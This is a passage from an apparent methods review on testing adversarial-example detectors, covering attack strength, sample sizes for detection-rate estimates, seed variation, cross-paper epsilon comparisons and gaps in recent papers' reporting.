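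CPR does worse when rejecting larger changes is also penalised. On MNIST at 0.3, with a penalty that falls gradually as the change grows, its loss was 0.133, against 0.097 for an adversarially trained classifier that rejects inputs with low confidence. MNIST digits remain easy to classify after fairly large changes, and CPR rejects many of these changed digits.

The case for flagging all tampering is that even a failed attack shows that someone is attacking. An attacker who fails at 2/255 may later succeed at 4/255, and an image that doesn't fool one classifier may fool another. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025), in *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*, present the detection of barely effective attacks as a strength of their method. In one example, a speech recogniser got 40% of the words wrong in an attacked recording and 50% wrong in a clean one, yet the detector's score was more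 than ten times higher for the attacked recording.

Whether a detector should flag harmless changes depends on what an alarm does. If an alarm only adds an entry to a security log, flagging them causes few problems and may give early warning. If it stops a car, frequent alarms over harmless changes could make the system unusable. The tester can serve both kinds of user by separately reporting the share of harmless altered images that the detector flags.

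### How many images and training runs

For a detection rate p measured on n attacked images, the margin of error at 95% confidence is approximately

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Measuring a 90% detection rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 864 attacked images. With 500 images, the margin is about 2.6 points. A rate near 50% requires the most images, about 2,400 for a 2-point margin. If the rate covers only successful attacks and 40% of attacks succeed at 2/255, the tester has to attack about 2,160 images to get 864 successes.

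Setting the threshold also requires many clean images. If it is set for a 1% false positive rate on 1,000 clean images, it depends on only 10 of them, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. With 10,000 clean images, that range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

Comparing two detectors takes fewer images if both are tested on the same ones. Suppose a detector trained at 4/255 catches 92% of 1,000 attacks at that strength, and the detector under test catches 90%. If the first catches 30 that the second misses, and the second catches 10 that the first misses, the margin of error on the 2-point difference is about 1.2 points. With a separate set of 1,000 images for each detector, the margin would be about 2.5 points, too wide to show a difference.

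A detector may do poorly at some strengths when trained with one random seed but not with another, and testing it on more images won't reveal this variation. The tester should therefore train each detector several times, perhaps with five seeds, and find each run's lowest detection rate across strengths before averaging over runs. Suppose one run detects 60% of attacks at 4/255 and another detects 60% at 6/255, while both detect 96% at every other strength. Averaging the two runs at each strength gives a lowest rate of 78%, but an attacker who can choose the strength could reduce either detector's rate to 60%.

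The lowest of several measured detection rates also tends to be too low by chance. If the true detection rate is 90% at all five strengths between 2/255 and 8/255, and the tester uses a separate set of 864 images for each, the lowest result will average about 88.8%. Measuring again at the strength with the lowest result, using new images, removes this bias.

### Comparing epsilon between papers

Budgets in different norms can differ greatly in size, even within one paper. Granese and colleagues tested l1 budgets, which limit the sum of all the changes, from 5 to 40, and l-infinity budgets from 0.0315 to 0.5. On a CIFAR-10 image, an attack that changes every value by the smallest l-infinity budget has an l1 size of about 97, more than twice the largest l1 budget. Their average results for the two norms therefore come from attacks of very different sizes.

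The meaning of an epsilon also depends on the pixel scale. Many programs divide pixel values by their standard deviation before passing them to the classifier. On CIFAR-10, that turns an epsilon of 8/255 into about 0.125. *GraphRectify* adjusts its attacks for this step so that 8/255 still refers to the original pixel scale.

Two attacks with the same epsilon, norm and scale can reduce a classifier's accuracy by very different amounts. In a small artificial example, Granese and colleagues reduced a classifier's accuracy to 50% using PGD with an epsilon of 1.2. When they used a different loss function, which pushes inputs towards the area where the classifier is least certain, they needed an epsilon of 5 for the same reduction. Reporting the classifier's accuracy and the average l2 size of the change at each epsilon would make results easier to compare.

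### What recent papers report

Many recent tests change the type of attack but keep the strength fixed. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used one PGD epsilon for each dataset, either 0.03 or 0.04, in both training and testing, so their careful comparison of detectors trained on different attacks can't show how those detectors would perform at 0.02. *GraphRectify* repeats its experiments with three random seeds, uses 1,024 test examples each time and includes attacks that target the detector, but all its attacks have a budget of 8/255.

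*Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* gives results at two attack strengths, 5/255 and 10/255, and reports that performance drops by less than 2% as attack strength rises. It doesn't make clear whether the detector tested at 10/255 was trained at 5/255 or trained afresh at 10/255. If it was trained afresh, the results don't measure transfer between strengths. The paper reports accuracy and F1 score but no false positive rate.

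Two other papers test a wider range of strengths, on detectors trained only on clean data. Mumcu and Yilmaz use the early layers of a classifier to predict the features in a later layer, and treat a large prediction error as a sign of attack. On one image classifier, their detector's AUC stayed the same for PGD at epsilons from 4/255 to 128/255. They count only the attacked images that the classifier gets wrong, and give no detection rate at a fixed threshold for this test. *A Few Large Shifts* also reports only AUC for its sweep, and shortens the detector's training to save computing time.
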